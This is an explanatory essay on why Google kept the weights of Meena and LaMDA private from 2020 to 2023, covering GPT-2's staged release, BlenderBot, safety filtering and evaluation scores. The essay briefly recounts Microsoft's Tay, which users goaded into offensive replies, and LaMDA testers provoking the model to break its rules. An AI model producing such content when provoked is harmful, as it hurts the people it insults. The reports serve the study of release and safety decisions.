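# Why Google withheld the weights of its largest language models, 2020 to 2023

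## What releasing a model's weights means, and what Google did before 2020

Between 2020 and 2023 Google announced four large language models, Meena, LaMDA, PaLM and PaLM 2, and let nobody outside the company download them. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words, and that people can then use for conversation, translation, summarising and many other tasks. Google had put its earlier models BERT and T5 online for anyone to copy free of charge, BERT in 2018 and T5 soon afterwards. The proposed explanations for the change are safety, reputation, commercial value and the cost of running such large systems. More than one may be true, and which is most plausible depends a good deal on what Google withheld in each case.

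### Weights, checkpoints and APIs

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text so that the model's predictions improve. After training, the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. A checkpoint is a file of saved weights. The largest version of T5 has about 11 billion weights, and its checkpoint on the *t5-11b* page of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, is a single file of 45.2 gigabytes, or roughly four bytes per weight. Anyone who has that file, the code to run it and a large enough machine can use the model for as long as they like without Google knowing.

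A model has open weights if outsiders may download them, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or code. The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send text to a model on the developer's servers and receive its output. The developer keeps the weights and can monitor what customers do, cap their usage and close their accounts.

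Having a model's weights hardly matters to someone who wants a letter drafted, but it matters a lot for research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights with more than 130 that used closed models. It sorted the work into eight uses. Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model so that it costs less to run and continuing its general training on new text. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly need the weights. Prompting, which means giving a model input and looking at its output, is the only use that doesn't need them, and the papers on closed models did almost nothing else. CSET picked the 250 papers because they needed weights, so their number doesn't show how much of all AI research depends on them. The narrow range of uses in the closed-model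 papers is more informative, though some of those researchers may have wanted only to prompt.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to make it good at a particular task, such as sorting legal documents. Some APIs offer limited fine-tuning, but users can't freely customise the method. Examining internals means recording the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output, and sometimes altering them to see what changes. Researchers do this to learn how a model arrives at an answer, but they can't do it through an API that returns only text.

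Releasing weights also lets researchers repeat an experiment on the same model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the model behind a commercial service changes, sometimes without notice, and that providers eventually retire old versions. They cite a test in which OpenAI's models had to identify whether a number was prime. The performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available. A downloaded checkpoint doesn't change. It also comes without the hidden instructions, filters and search tools that a developer may add to a model, which make it hard to tell whether a result comes from the model itself.

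Some of these limits come from providers' policies rather than from APIs themselves. A provider could promise lasting access to exact versions, and Michaelov and colleagues note that OpenAI served the original GPT-3 without the wrapping. They see no such remedy for research on a model's inner mechanisms. They consider closed models unsuitable for that work, and even open weights only sometimes enough, because some questions also require the training data or code.

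### Three separate decisions

A developer also decides whether people may use the model through a demo or product, and how much information to release about it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives examples of these decisions. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and offered the model through an API. Meta opened a public demo of its language model Galactica and closed it within three days, after critics warned of disinformation. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the GPT-3 versions on its API, and outsiders worked them out with a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective.

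A developer can publish a paper about a model without letting outsiders use it, as DeepMind, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, did with Gopher. Some of these decisions are also harder to undo than others. Meta could take its demo down, but a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

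A company's likely motives for withholding a demo also differ from its motives for withholding weights. Fear of headlines about an insulting chatbot is a strong reason to keep a demo private, but a weaker reason to keep weights from researchers. A company that fears imitators has a strong reason to guard its weights and training methods, though it might welcome a popular demo. Most of the reporting on Google's internal debates concerns demos and products, so it is not direct evidence about weights.

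### BERT and T5

Google published BERT, a model for analysing text, at the start of November 2018. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced the code and several trained models, and the European Open Source AI Index's *BERT* entry gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Google later released T5 under the same licence. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Lee and colleagues, 2019) described T5 as a model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. On 24 February 2020, *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (Roberts and Raffel, 2020) presented the model on Google's research blog in sizes of up to 11 billion parameters, along with the code and C4, the cleaned collection of web text on which the team had trained it. Google withheld the weights of another model, Meena, that same year,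 so its change in practice has no exact date.

Researchers came to count on such releases, partly because they saved so much work. Devlin and Chang expected that most people using BERT would never need to do pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Starting from Google's files, anyone could train a state-of-the-art question-answering system in about 30 minutes on a chip rented from Google, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, adds that open copies of BERT and its multilingual version may help people adapt them to languages with too little text of their own. Researchers also counted on releases because of scientific custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, says that sharing code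 and models was "routine and expected" in the field. Experiments in AI consist largely of training a model and measuring it, and no description of the model is as complete as the model itself. Without it, readers have to take the scores on trust. Shevlane worries that this custom treats models as scientific findings when they are also working machines, which strangers can use in ways that no peer reviewer considers.

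### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI broke with the custom on 14 February 2019, when it introduced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a coherent page of prose, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version. It withheld the large model's weights, the training data and the training code, citing the risk of misuse for fake news articles, impersonation, spam and automated abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

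OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 over the following nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and arranged for four research institutions to study the model. It called the process a staged release, but it began using that name only in May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance. In February it had promised only a further public discussion in six months.

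It is hard to say whether the delay did any good. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse. Talk of misusing GPT-2 had declined by mid-May, and it came from people with little technical skill, but they admit that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been of much use to propagandists, and there is no comparison case to show which. OpenAI could also achieve only so much by waiting, because a group at Brown University published a similar model in August, before the full GPT-2 was out. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out a drawback within days, which was that outsiders could not fully verify the results in the meantime.

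The episode set off a wide argument about what AI researchers should publish. CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* calls it the most attention-grabbing AI governance discussion of 2019. It was therefore the obvious precedent when Google announced Meena the next year. Google's researchers knew about GPT-2. Roberts and Raffel mention it in the T5 announcement as an excellent generator of realistic text, though they do not discuss how OpenAI released it. It is plausible that OpenAI's example shaped Google's choices, but this is an inference. The two cases also ended differently, because OpenAI did publish GPT-2's weights.

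### Degrees of openness

Irene Solaiman, who was first author on OpenAI's report, had moved to Hugging Face by the time she wrote her 2023 paper. In it she describes six levels of access instead of just open and closed.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, even if a paper describes the model | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Get access step by step, on the developer's timetable | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
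| Hosted | Try the model on a web page or in an app | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Query the model from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model on their own machines | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Obtain the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The scheme is slightly inconsistent, since only one of its levels, staged release, is a timetable. A developer can also restrict who has access at several of the other levels, for instance by letting only approved applicants download a model. Solaiman doubts that download restrictions work for long, because researchers share files with one another.

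She then placed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on this scale by how their developers first released them. Language models with fewer than about six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end. Larger ones, especially from big companies, tended to be closed, and restrictions became more common after GPT-2. Across language models and image, audio and video generators, Google and DeepMind accounted for the largest number of closed systems, while OpenAI restricted access without shutting it off entirely more often than any other company.

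Solaiman drew on existing trackers and does not present the count as exhaustive. She suggests that more powerful models may need more deliberation because of their risks, but she also notes that many large companies could by then build a language model and keep it closed. Her data cannot separate these two explanations, because the largest models mostly came from the largest companies. Some exceptions show that size alone did not force developers to keep a model closed. T5's largest version was well over the six-billion-parameter threshold, and Google published it, as well as later checkpoints of other models. Meta let researchers download a model with 175 billion parameters, and BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, has 176 billion.

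Publishing a model's weights also doesn't mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it in practice. Practical use depends on money, hardware, how much technical skill the model requires, and whether it offers what people need, such as support for their own language. Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it locally takes at least $200,000 worth of GPUs. ChatGPT's weights are closed, but people can use it just by typing. In a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) asked how many people in the room had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves, and far fewer had hosted one.

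Few people had the hardware to run PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. If Google had released the weights, far fewer researchers could have used them directly than used BERT, and so could fewer people with bad intentions, unless a company had hosted the model for them, as several now do with Llama. Google could have reached almost anyone with a free chat page while keeping the weights on its own servers.

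## Meena: the 2020 chatbot whose checkpoint Google considered releasing

Google announced Meena, a chatbot meant to converse about any subject, on 28 January 2020. It withheld Meena's weights, but less than four weeks later it presented T5 with open weights, including those of the largest version, which is more than four times as big as Meena. Size therefore doesn't explain the decision. Google may have treated the two models differently because T5 was a general tool for researchers to adapt, while Meena was ready to talk to people and could say something offensive.

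### How Meena worked

Meena was a single neural network that learned to converse by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), whereas many earlier chatbots combined hand-written rules with stored replies. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues trained it on 341 gigabytes of text, about 40 billion words, from public social media conversations, as they describe in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They treated each discussion as a tree in which replies branch off from a first message. From these trees they took 867 million examples, each with a reply and up to seven of the messages before it.

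The researchers also removed some messages from Meena's training text, including those with web links, those from accounts with "bot" in the name, and those that a commercial classifier marked as potentially unsafe or offensive. When they removed a message, they also removed all the replies below it. The best version of Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained for 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips.

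To answer a message, Meena generated 20 possible replies and picked the one it gave the highest probability. Some replies were surprisingly good. When someone asked whether horses go to Harvard, Meena replied that horses go to "Hayvard", and the researchers could not find that joke in the training data. Other replies were nonsense, and VentureBeat's *With Google's Meena, are AI assistants about to get a lot smarter?* cited one about living in southern Arizona and having plenty of surfing there.

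### The SSA score

The researchers devised a score called the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) to compare chatbots. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, judged whether each of a bot's replies made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. The SSA is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. If someone writes "I love tennis," the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply about never getting enough of Roger Federer is both sensible and specific.

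The second question, about specificity, is meant to catch evasive bots. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, so its SSA, the average of the two scores, was 35%. People chatting with one another scored 97% for sense and 75% for specificity, an SSA of 86%. The basic version of Meena scored 72%, while the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot each scored 56%. A change in how Meena chose its words raised its score to 74%, and a rule that removed replies repeating earlier ones brought the full version to 79%.

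The full version also had a safety classifier, which discarded candidate replies that looked sensitive or toxic. The classifier and the repetition rule were separate from the weights. Google could have kept them in place on a demo, but anyone with the checkpoint could have run the model without them. It is hard to tell how much this would have mattered, because the SSA does not measure offensiveness and the main text of the paper gives no figure for how often Meena's replies were offensive, with or without the classifier.

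### What Google said in January 2020

Adiwardana and Luong (2020) discussed release in two sentences near the end of Meena's announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. They called safety and bias a key focus and wrote that, because of the challenges involved, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They also wrote that Google was evaluating the risks and benefits of releasing the checkpoint and "may choose to make it available in the coming months" to help research.

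So Google's stated reason, safety and bias, applies to the demo. Google had announced only a review of the weights, and the word "however" in the second sentence sets the checkpoint apart from the demo as something Google might still release. This commitment was much looser than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, since Google gave no timetable and didn't say what findings would allow a release.

It is a little odd that Google ruled out the demo but left the checkpoint open, because the checkpoint arguably posed the greater risk of harm. Google could not have recalled it or kept the safety classifier attached. The decision makes somewhat more sense if Google was mainly worried about embarrassment, since everything the demo produced would have appeared under its name. Google may also have thought that the benefits of releasing the checkpoint were large enough to deserve a separate decision,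 since researchers can do far more with a checkpoint than with a chat page. The announcement's phrase about evaluating risks and benefits may also have been a polite way of putting the question off.

Later writers have sometimes confused the two decisions. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) cite the announcement correctly, giving safety as a reason for withholding the demo and mentioning separately that Google did not open-source the model. A year later, many of the same researchers published a shorter version of that work, *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022), in which they write that Google cited safety challenges as a reason for "not releasing the model". Anyone who reads only the later paper would think that Google had explained why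 it withheld the weights.

### What became of the checkpoint

Google does not appear to have released the checkpoint. Three months after the announcement, researchers at Facebook who wanted to test Meena found it unavailable, and Dinan and colleagues reported the same in July 2021. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) left Meena out of an experiment because it was "not currently available for public testing". The experimenters instead used a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook, which they could run on their own computer.

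Google does not seem to have announced how its review ended. The team soon gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, which would have made a checkpoint of the older model less interesting to Google and to everyone else. The review may therefore never have formally ended, though this is a guess based on the order of events. If it is right, Google may never have decided to keep the weights private for good.

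The lack of a checkpoint made Google's results hard to verify. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a survey of large models, calls it "one big drawback" that Google did not open-source Meena's code, and says that no research group could reproduce the results. The missing code was probably a smaller obstacle than the data and computing power. Adiwardana and colleagues named the public software library they used to train Meena, but an outsider would also have needed the 341 gigabytes of conversations and a month on a very large machine. One programmer published a small imitation on GitHub, called *meena chatbot*, with a downloadable checkpoint. It scored about as well as the original at predicting the next token, but it had learned from different text, so the two scores are not really comparable.

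Google's researchers had faced the same difficulty when comparing Meena with other chatbots. They could test Microsoft's DialoGPT because Microsoft had published its weights, though they had to write their own code to turn its predictions into replies. XiaoIce, a Mandarin-language chatbot, had no public API, so Google staff volunteers chatted with it through the social network Weibo, mostly from one shared account. XiaoIce's developers later told the researchers that sharing an account harmed its performance. XiaoIce scored 31%, and it is unclear how much of the gap between it and Meena came from the testing method.

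In early 2020, Google had no settled practice to follow or break when releasing models that write fluent text. Clark observed in *Curve-fitting conversation with Meena*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI from shortly after the announcement, that each large developer was trying its own release strategy. Microsoft had chosen a different compromise for DialoGPT, leaving out the interface for generating text to discourage casual misuse. The chip maker NVIDIA had mentioned a larger model, Megatron, but released no part of it.

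### The limited release that Google's leaders refused

In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article Fox Business carried as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, that the Meena team had wanted to release its chatbot, even if only in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to the article, Google's leaders refused on the ground that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. The source for the refusal is Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the Meena paper.

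Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced the principles in 2018, after employees protested against a contract to help the US military identify drone targets. One of the seven is that AI tools should be "built and tested for safety". This rule can justify almost any decision about a chatbot, because it doesn't specify how safe the chatbot must be. The article doesn't mention any test that Meena failed or any standard it would have had to meet.

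The article is the closest thing to direct evidence about the weights, but it doesn't establish whether the Meena team wanted to make them public. The team could have wanted to publish smaller versions first or give selected institutions access, as OpenAI did, or to offer a demo to a few users. The article also says that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two researchers on the project who later left Google, pushed for access for outside researchers and then for a public demo. Neither request necessarily involves weights that anyone can download. The article does not date the refusal, so the leaders may have refused before the January announcement or because of the review it promised.

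Nemade was in a position to know what reason the leaders gave, but he may not have known all of their reasons. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years". This is compatible with Nemade's account and suggests that the AI principles were not the only reason. But the reply is vague and covers several years, including the period after Meena became LaMDA.

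### The example of Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay and had to shut it down after users goaded it into offensive replies, including support for Adolf Hitler. According to Fox Business, the episode made some Google employees worry about the risks of programs like Meena.

Tay was an obvious warning for any large company with a chatbot that had learned from social media. Dinan and colleagues named a type of failure after it, the Instigator (Tay) Effect, in which a chatbot produces harmful content itself rather than agreeing with a user's harmful remark or giving dangerous advice. Bergman and colleagues add that such content is a reputational risk for the organisation that releases the model, and they cite Tay as their example. VentureBeat discussed Meena's missing demo under the heading "AI as a public relations risk".

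There are some signs that Meena could have gone the same way. Google published about 100 conversations with Meena on GitHub, and Facebook's researchers noted that Google had first removed some toxic ones. The humans may have written the offensive parts, and Google did not say how many conversations it had removed. Still, Google had filtered Meena's training data for offensive language and added a classifier for its replies, and it evidently didn't trust these measures enough to let strangers test them.

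However, Tay is a precedent for demos and products. Microsoft ran Tay itself and had no outside copies to worry about, so it could end the episode by switching the chatbot off. Companies learned from Tay that the public will try to make a chatbot misbehave and that the press will blame the owner. That lesson is less relevant to giving weights to a university laboratory, although someone could still have used them to produce a screenshot of Google's chatbot praising Hitler.

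### Facebook's BlenderBot

Facebook faced much the same choice three months later and released the weights of its chatbot, BlenderBot, when it announced the model on 29 April 2020. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The largest was 3.6 times the size of Meena, and the middle one roughly copied Meena's architecture. Roller and colleagues posted download instructions on the project's web page and explained there that the middle version would run on a single 16-gigabyte GPU, while the largest needed at least two 32-gigabyte ones.

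Like Meena, BlenderBot first learned from social media, using 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Facebook then fine-tuned it on smaller sets of conversations written by crowd workers to display personality, knowledge and empathy, mostly under instructions to avoid toxic language. The fine-tuning made it safer and more pleasant. When the researchers gave the smallest version prompts from Reddit, a classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies as unsafe before fine-tuning and 9.5% after. On prompts from one of the politer sets, the share fell from 12.1% to 1.6%.

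These figures are far from zero, and Facebook's researchers acknowledged in the paper that "we have not mitigated all safety issues". They repeated the warning on the download page, supplied a chat program with a safety filter, and recommended that people use the models for research on safety. They argued that releasing the weights would help other researchers understand and fix the problems. Google had called the same unsolved problems of safety and bias an obstacle to its demo.

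The researchers also wanted to show that BlenderBot was better than Meena. They couldn't talk to Meena, so they worked from the transcripts that Google had published. They collected 100 conversations with BlenderBot, showed raters one conversation from each chatbot side by side, and asked which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time and which sounded more human. The 2.7-billion-parameter version won by 75% to 25% on the first question and 65% to 35% on the second. (Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) gives 67% for the second.)

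This is weaker evidence than it looks. Google had removed toxic conversations from the Meena transcripts, which may have made Meena look better. According to Roller and colleagues, the people talking to Meena were Google employees who knew which chatbot it was, whereas Facebook used crowd workers. BlenderBot's advantage also depended heavily on the length of its replies. Facebook had set a minimum length, and the replies averaged about 21 tokens against Meena's 10. Without the minimum, the same model tied with Meena on the first question and was slightly behind on the second, at 46% to 54%. With Meena's weights, Facebook's researchers could have given Meena a minimum length too, to see how much of the difference was due to the model. They could also have had the same people talk to both chatbots. They complained that Google had not released its test conversations or the exact wording of its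 SSA questions.

BlenderBot's release at the end of April 2020 weakened one possible argument for withholding Meena's weights, that doing so would prevent misuse. Anyone who wanted a fluent chatbot of Meena's size for spam or deception could now download one, so Google was no longer preventing much misuse by holding back its own. The risk to Google's reputation was unchanged, because an offensive reply from BlenderBot would embarrass Facebook, not Google. But Facebook also had a reputation to lose and knew about Tay, and it still released the weights. Google may have had more to lose, or a less safe chatbot, but outsiders could not compare the safety of the two without access to Meena.

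### A framework for deciding

In 2021, Emily Dinan, who had worked on BlenderBot, and her co-authors suggested eight things for researchers to consider when deciding whether to release a model. They said researchers should state the model's intended use, identify its likely audience, imagine the benefits and harms, and test for them as far as they can. Researchers should also consult people outside their team, adopt policies that limit harm, tell users what they need to know, and give them a way to report problems. The framework does not determine whether a model should be released, and Dinan and her colleagues did not want it to block useful research except in extreme cases. Several of them worked at Facebook, which had already released a chatbot, so they were not neutral.

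Two imaginary cases in the paper happen to match Google's two decisions about Meena. In one, researchers want to release the weights of a chatbot with several billion parameters. In the other, they also want to put a small demo on a website.

| Consideration | Releasing the weights | Opening a small demo |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Letting other researchers repeat and extend the work | Studying how people talk to the chatbot, or showing the public what it can do |
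| Audience | Hard to predict in size, but mostly people with technical skills | As large as the developer allows, and possibly without technical knowledge |
| Policies | A restrictive licence, release on request, or staged release | Passwords, a minimum age, a cap on users, and closing the demo if problems appear |
| Information for users | A document describing the model, its proper uses and any test results | A short notice that includes the fact that they are talking to a machine |
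| Reports of problems | A public page that the developers monitor | A reporting function in the demo itself |

On this analysis, a demo is easier to control, while the weights go to a smaller and better-informed group. Which is safer depends on the harm. Limiting the number of demo users does a lot to protect the public from insults, but a single user with a screenshot can cause a scandal. A restrictive licence may deter a company from building a careless product, but it won't stop someone who intends to break its terms.

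The framework also shows that Google had several options between publishing Meena's checkpoint and withholding it. It could have sent the weights only to researchers who applied with a plan for using them. Dinan and colleagues point out that this preserves reproducibility and limits unintended uses, but requires staff time to judge the applications. Google could also have released a smaller version of Meena first. Either option would have resembled the limited release that the team reportedly wanted. Google does not appear to have said whether its review considered them.

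## LaMDA: from a 2021 keynote to a restricted demo and then Bard

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a chatbot that grew out of Meena. Google never let outsiders download LaMDA's weights, but it gradually let them talk to the model. Google played two recorded conversations in May 2021, opened a restricted app in 2022, and in March 2023 began letting the public use Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. Because Google was by then withholding only the weights, the case helps separate its reasons for withholding demos from its reasons for withholding weights.

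### The keynote and the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Sundar Pichai presented LaMDA on 18 May 2021 at Google's annual developer conference. He played two recordings of the model answering questions, first as the dwarf planet Pluto and then as a paper aeroplane. The Next Web (2021) noted that the answers given as Pluto included a complaint about being under-appreciated. Fox Business reported that researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. LaMDA was not yet in any product, but 9to5Google reported that Google meant to use it in its voice assistant, search engine and office software.

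In the blog post *LaMDA*, which accompanied the keynote, Google wrote that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that even after careful vetting of the training text a model "can still be put to ill use". This last concern is about misuse by other people, so it could support withholding weights as well as demos, but Google did not draw that conclusion or mention releasing the model. Sixteen months earlier, it had said that it might release Meena's checkpoint. This time it pointed researchers to its open-source tools for analysing models and training data, which are of little use for studying a model they can't access.

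By then Google was in a public argument about the dangers of such models. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. In late 2020 she said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In May 2021 the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, and Pichai demonstrated LaMDA a week later.

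Current and former employees told the newspaper behind the Fox Business article that controversies like this one made executives wary of public demos, which could damage Google's reputation and its search advertising. If LaMDA had insulted someone in public, news stories would probably have mentioned that a researcher who had warned about such programs no longer worked at Google. But the employees were talking about demos, and the reported quarrel with Gebru was over whether Google's staff should publish a critical paper, so neither is evidence of why Google didn't release the weights for download.

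### De Freitas and Shazeer leave

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the two researchers who had pushed for wider access to Meena, kept pushing after it became LaMDA. Google had previously given away work that Shazeer helped create, including T5 and the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of these models.

From 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demo. When the two men prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose software lets people create and chat with bots that play figures such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they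 would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Google's leaders were evidently willing to risk losing two of their leading researchers over this, which suggests that their caution was real, whatever the reason for it. A spokesman told the newspaper that a research prototype is still far from something the public can safely rely on every day, and that Google must take more care than smaller startups. That is a reasonable argument against releasing a product, but a poor one against giving the weights to researchers, who would have expected a prototype. Nobody quoted in the article describes De Freitas or Shazeer as wanting to publish the weights, and their company's first offering was also a chat service.

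### The design of LaMDA

Google published the details in January 2022 in *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which describes three versions of the model, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The largest had about 50 times as many parameters as Meena. Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as it used for Meena, and the training took almost 58 days on 1,024 of the company's AI chips. Half of the text came from conversations on public forums. The rest included Wikipedia, programming sites, other web pages and C4, the collection Google had released with T5.

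Google shared a fair amount of information about LaMDA at this stage. The paper gives the model's size and architecture, the mix of its training data, the instructions to the people who rated it, and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. It even cites Gebru's paper among the research on bias.

LaMDA was useful for more than conversation. According to Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in *LaMDA*, a blog post about the paper, researchers across Google had widely used the version from the first stage of training, for instance to study how models write programs and change the style of a text. Outsiders had used BERT and T5 for this kind of work, but only people inside Google could freely use LaMDA for it.

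### How the safety method worked

Google's leaders had reportedly cited the company's AI principles as a reason not to release Meena. The LaMDA team turned those principles into a list of rules for judging the model's replies. LaMDA was not supposed to cause harm, for example by giving medical or financial advice, or to demean groups of people with slurs or stereotypes. It was also not supposed to spread harmful misinformation or to support or oppose political candidates.

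The team then collected 8,000 conversations between people and LaMDA, which included about 48,000 replies from the model. Some participants chatted naturally, others raised sensitive topics, and others tried to provoke LaMDA into breaking the rules. The researchers warned them that no safety filters were active.

Three crowd workers read each reply and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it broke each rule. A reply counted as safe only if at least two of them answered "no" on every rule. About 86% of the replies met this standard. Other crowd workers rated a separate set of conversations for quality, marking whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. The first two qualities came from the Meena team's SSA score, and the third was new.

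Next, the team trained LaMDA to predict these ratings. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and the workers' rating of 1 or 0, which was the token the model had to predict. LaMDA could then compute the probability that an unrated reply was unsafe. The same network therefore wrote and rated the replies, whereas Meena had relied on a separate classifier.

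In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies to each message and computed a safety score for each one. The system dropped every candidate whose score fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by this formula, in which P is the predicted probability that the reply has the quality:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

LaMDA showed the user only the candidate reply with the highest total, which was three times the probability that the reply was sensible, plus the probabilities that it was specific and interesting. Suppose two candidates passed the safety threshold (the numbers here are invented). One is bland, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 3.1. The other is livelier but makes a little less sense, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5, so the user sees the livelier one. Any reply that failed the safety threshold was removed before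 the ranking, even if it would have had a higher total.

The team also used the ratings to clean up training data. LaMDA rated 2.5 million turns of conversation from its original training text, and the team trained it further on the 800,000 rated safe and of good quality. This training changed the weights, so its effect does not depend on any filter.

### Results for safety and factual accuracy

To test safety, the researchers set aside 1,166 of the conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA. These had 1,458 turns. The model wrote a new reply at each turn, and three crowd workers judged each reply as before.

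The researchers also tested factual accuracy, using a measure called groundedness, the share of replies containing claims about the world that an authoritative source supports. To improve it, they trained LaMDA to check its first drafts with a search system, a calculator and a translator. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft said she had influenced the painter Miró. This was very unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions only in the 1970s. LaMDA sent two queries to the search system, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

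Thoppilan and colleagues report these results:

| Version | Parameters | Replies judged safe | Factual replies traceable to a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training only | 2 billion | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| First stage of training only | 8 billion | 87.5% | 47.1% |
| First stage of training only | 137 billion | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| With training and filtering for quality and safety | 137 billion | 94.6% | 67.9% |
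| Complete LaMDA, with fact-checking | 2 billion | 93.8% | 53.0% |
| Complete LaMDA, with fact-checking | 8 billion | 93.5% | 64.6% |
| Complete LaMDA, with fact-checking | 137 billion | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making the model bigger did little for safety, but the safety method cut the share of unsafe replies from 12% to 4.8%. Thoppilan and colleagues write that LaMDA was "still far" from the level of crowd workers who answered the same messages. The gap was at most 4.8 percentage points, which is what it would be if the workers never gave an unsafe reply. But LaMDA could still have failed several times as often as they did. If the workers had given an unsafe reply 1% of the time, for example, LaMDA's rate would have been almost five times theirs.

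These figures don't show how LaMDA would have behaved with ordinary users. The test was deliberately hard, which probably makes the model look worse than it was. But the researchers admit that their testers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones, which will come up when a company opens a chatbot to millions of people. All the raters were in the United States. Cheng and Thoppilan call the safety measure "very early work".

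Sources supported only 73.2% of LaMDA's factual replies, and LaMDA gave a citation in just 65% of the cases that needed one. In one published conversation it correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon, then added that he had brought back moon rocks.

The researchers did not set a score at which LaMDA would be safe enough to release. They wrote that it was not the final version but "just a recipe for generating 'LaMDAs'", from which Google could eventually make products. An outsider would have struggled to follow the recipe because it required both the computing power and the thousands of rated conversations, and the researchers had told participants that they would not release the conversations.

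### Whether the safety method justified closed weights

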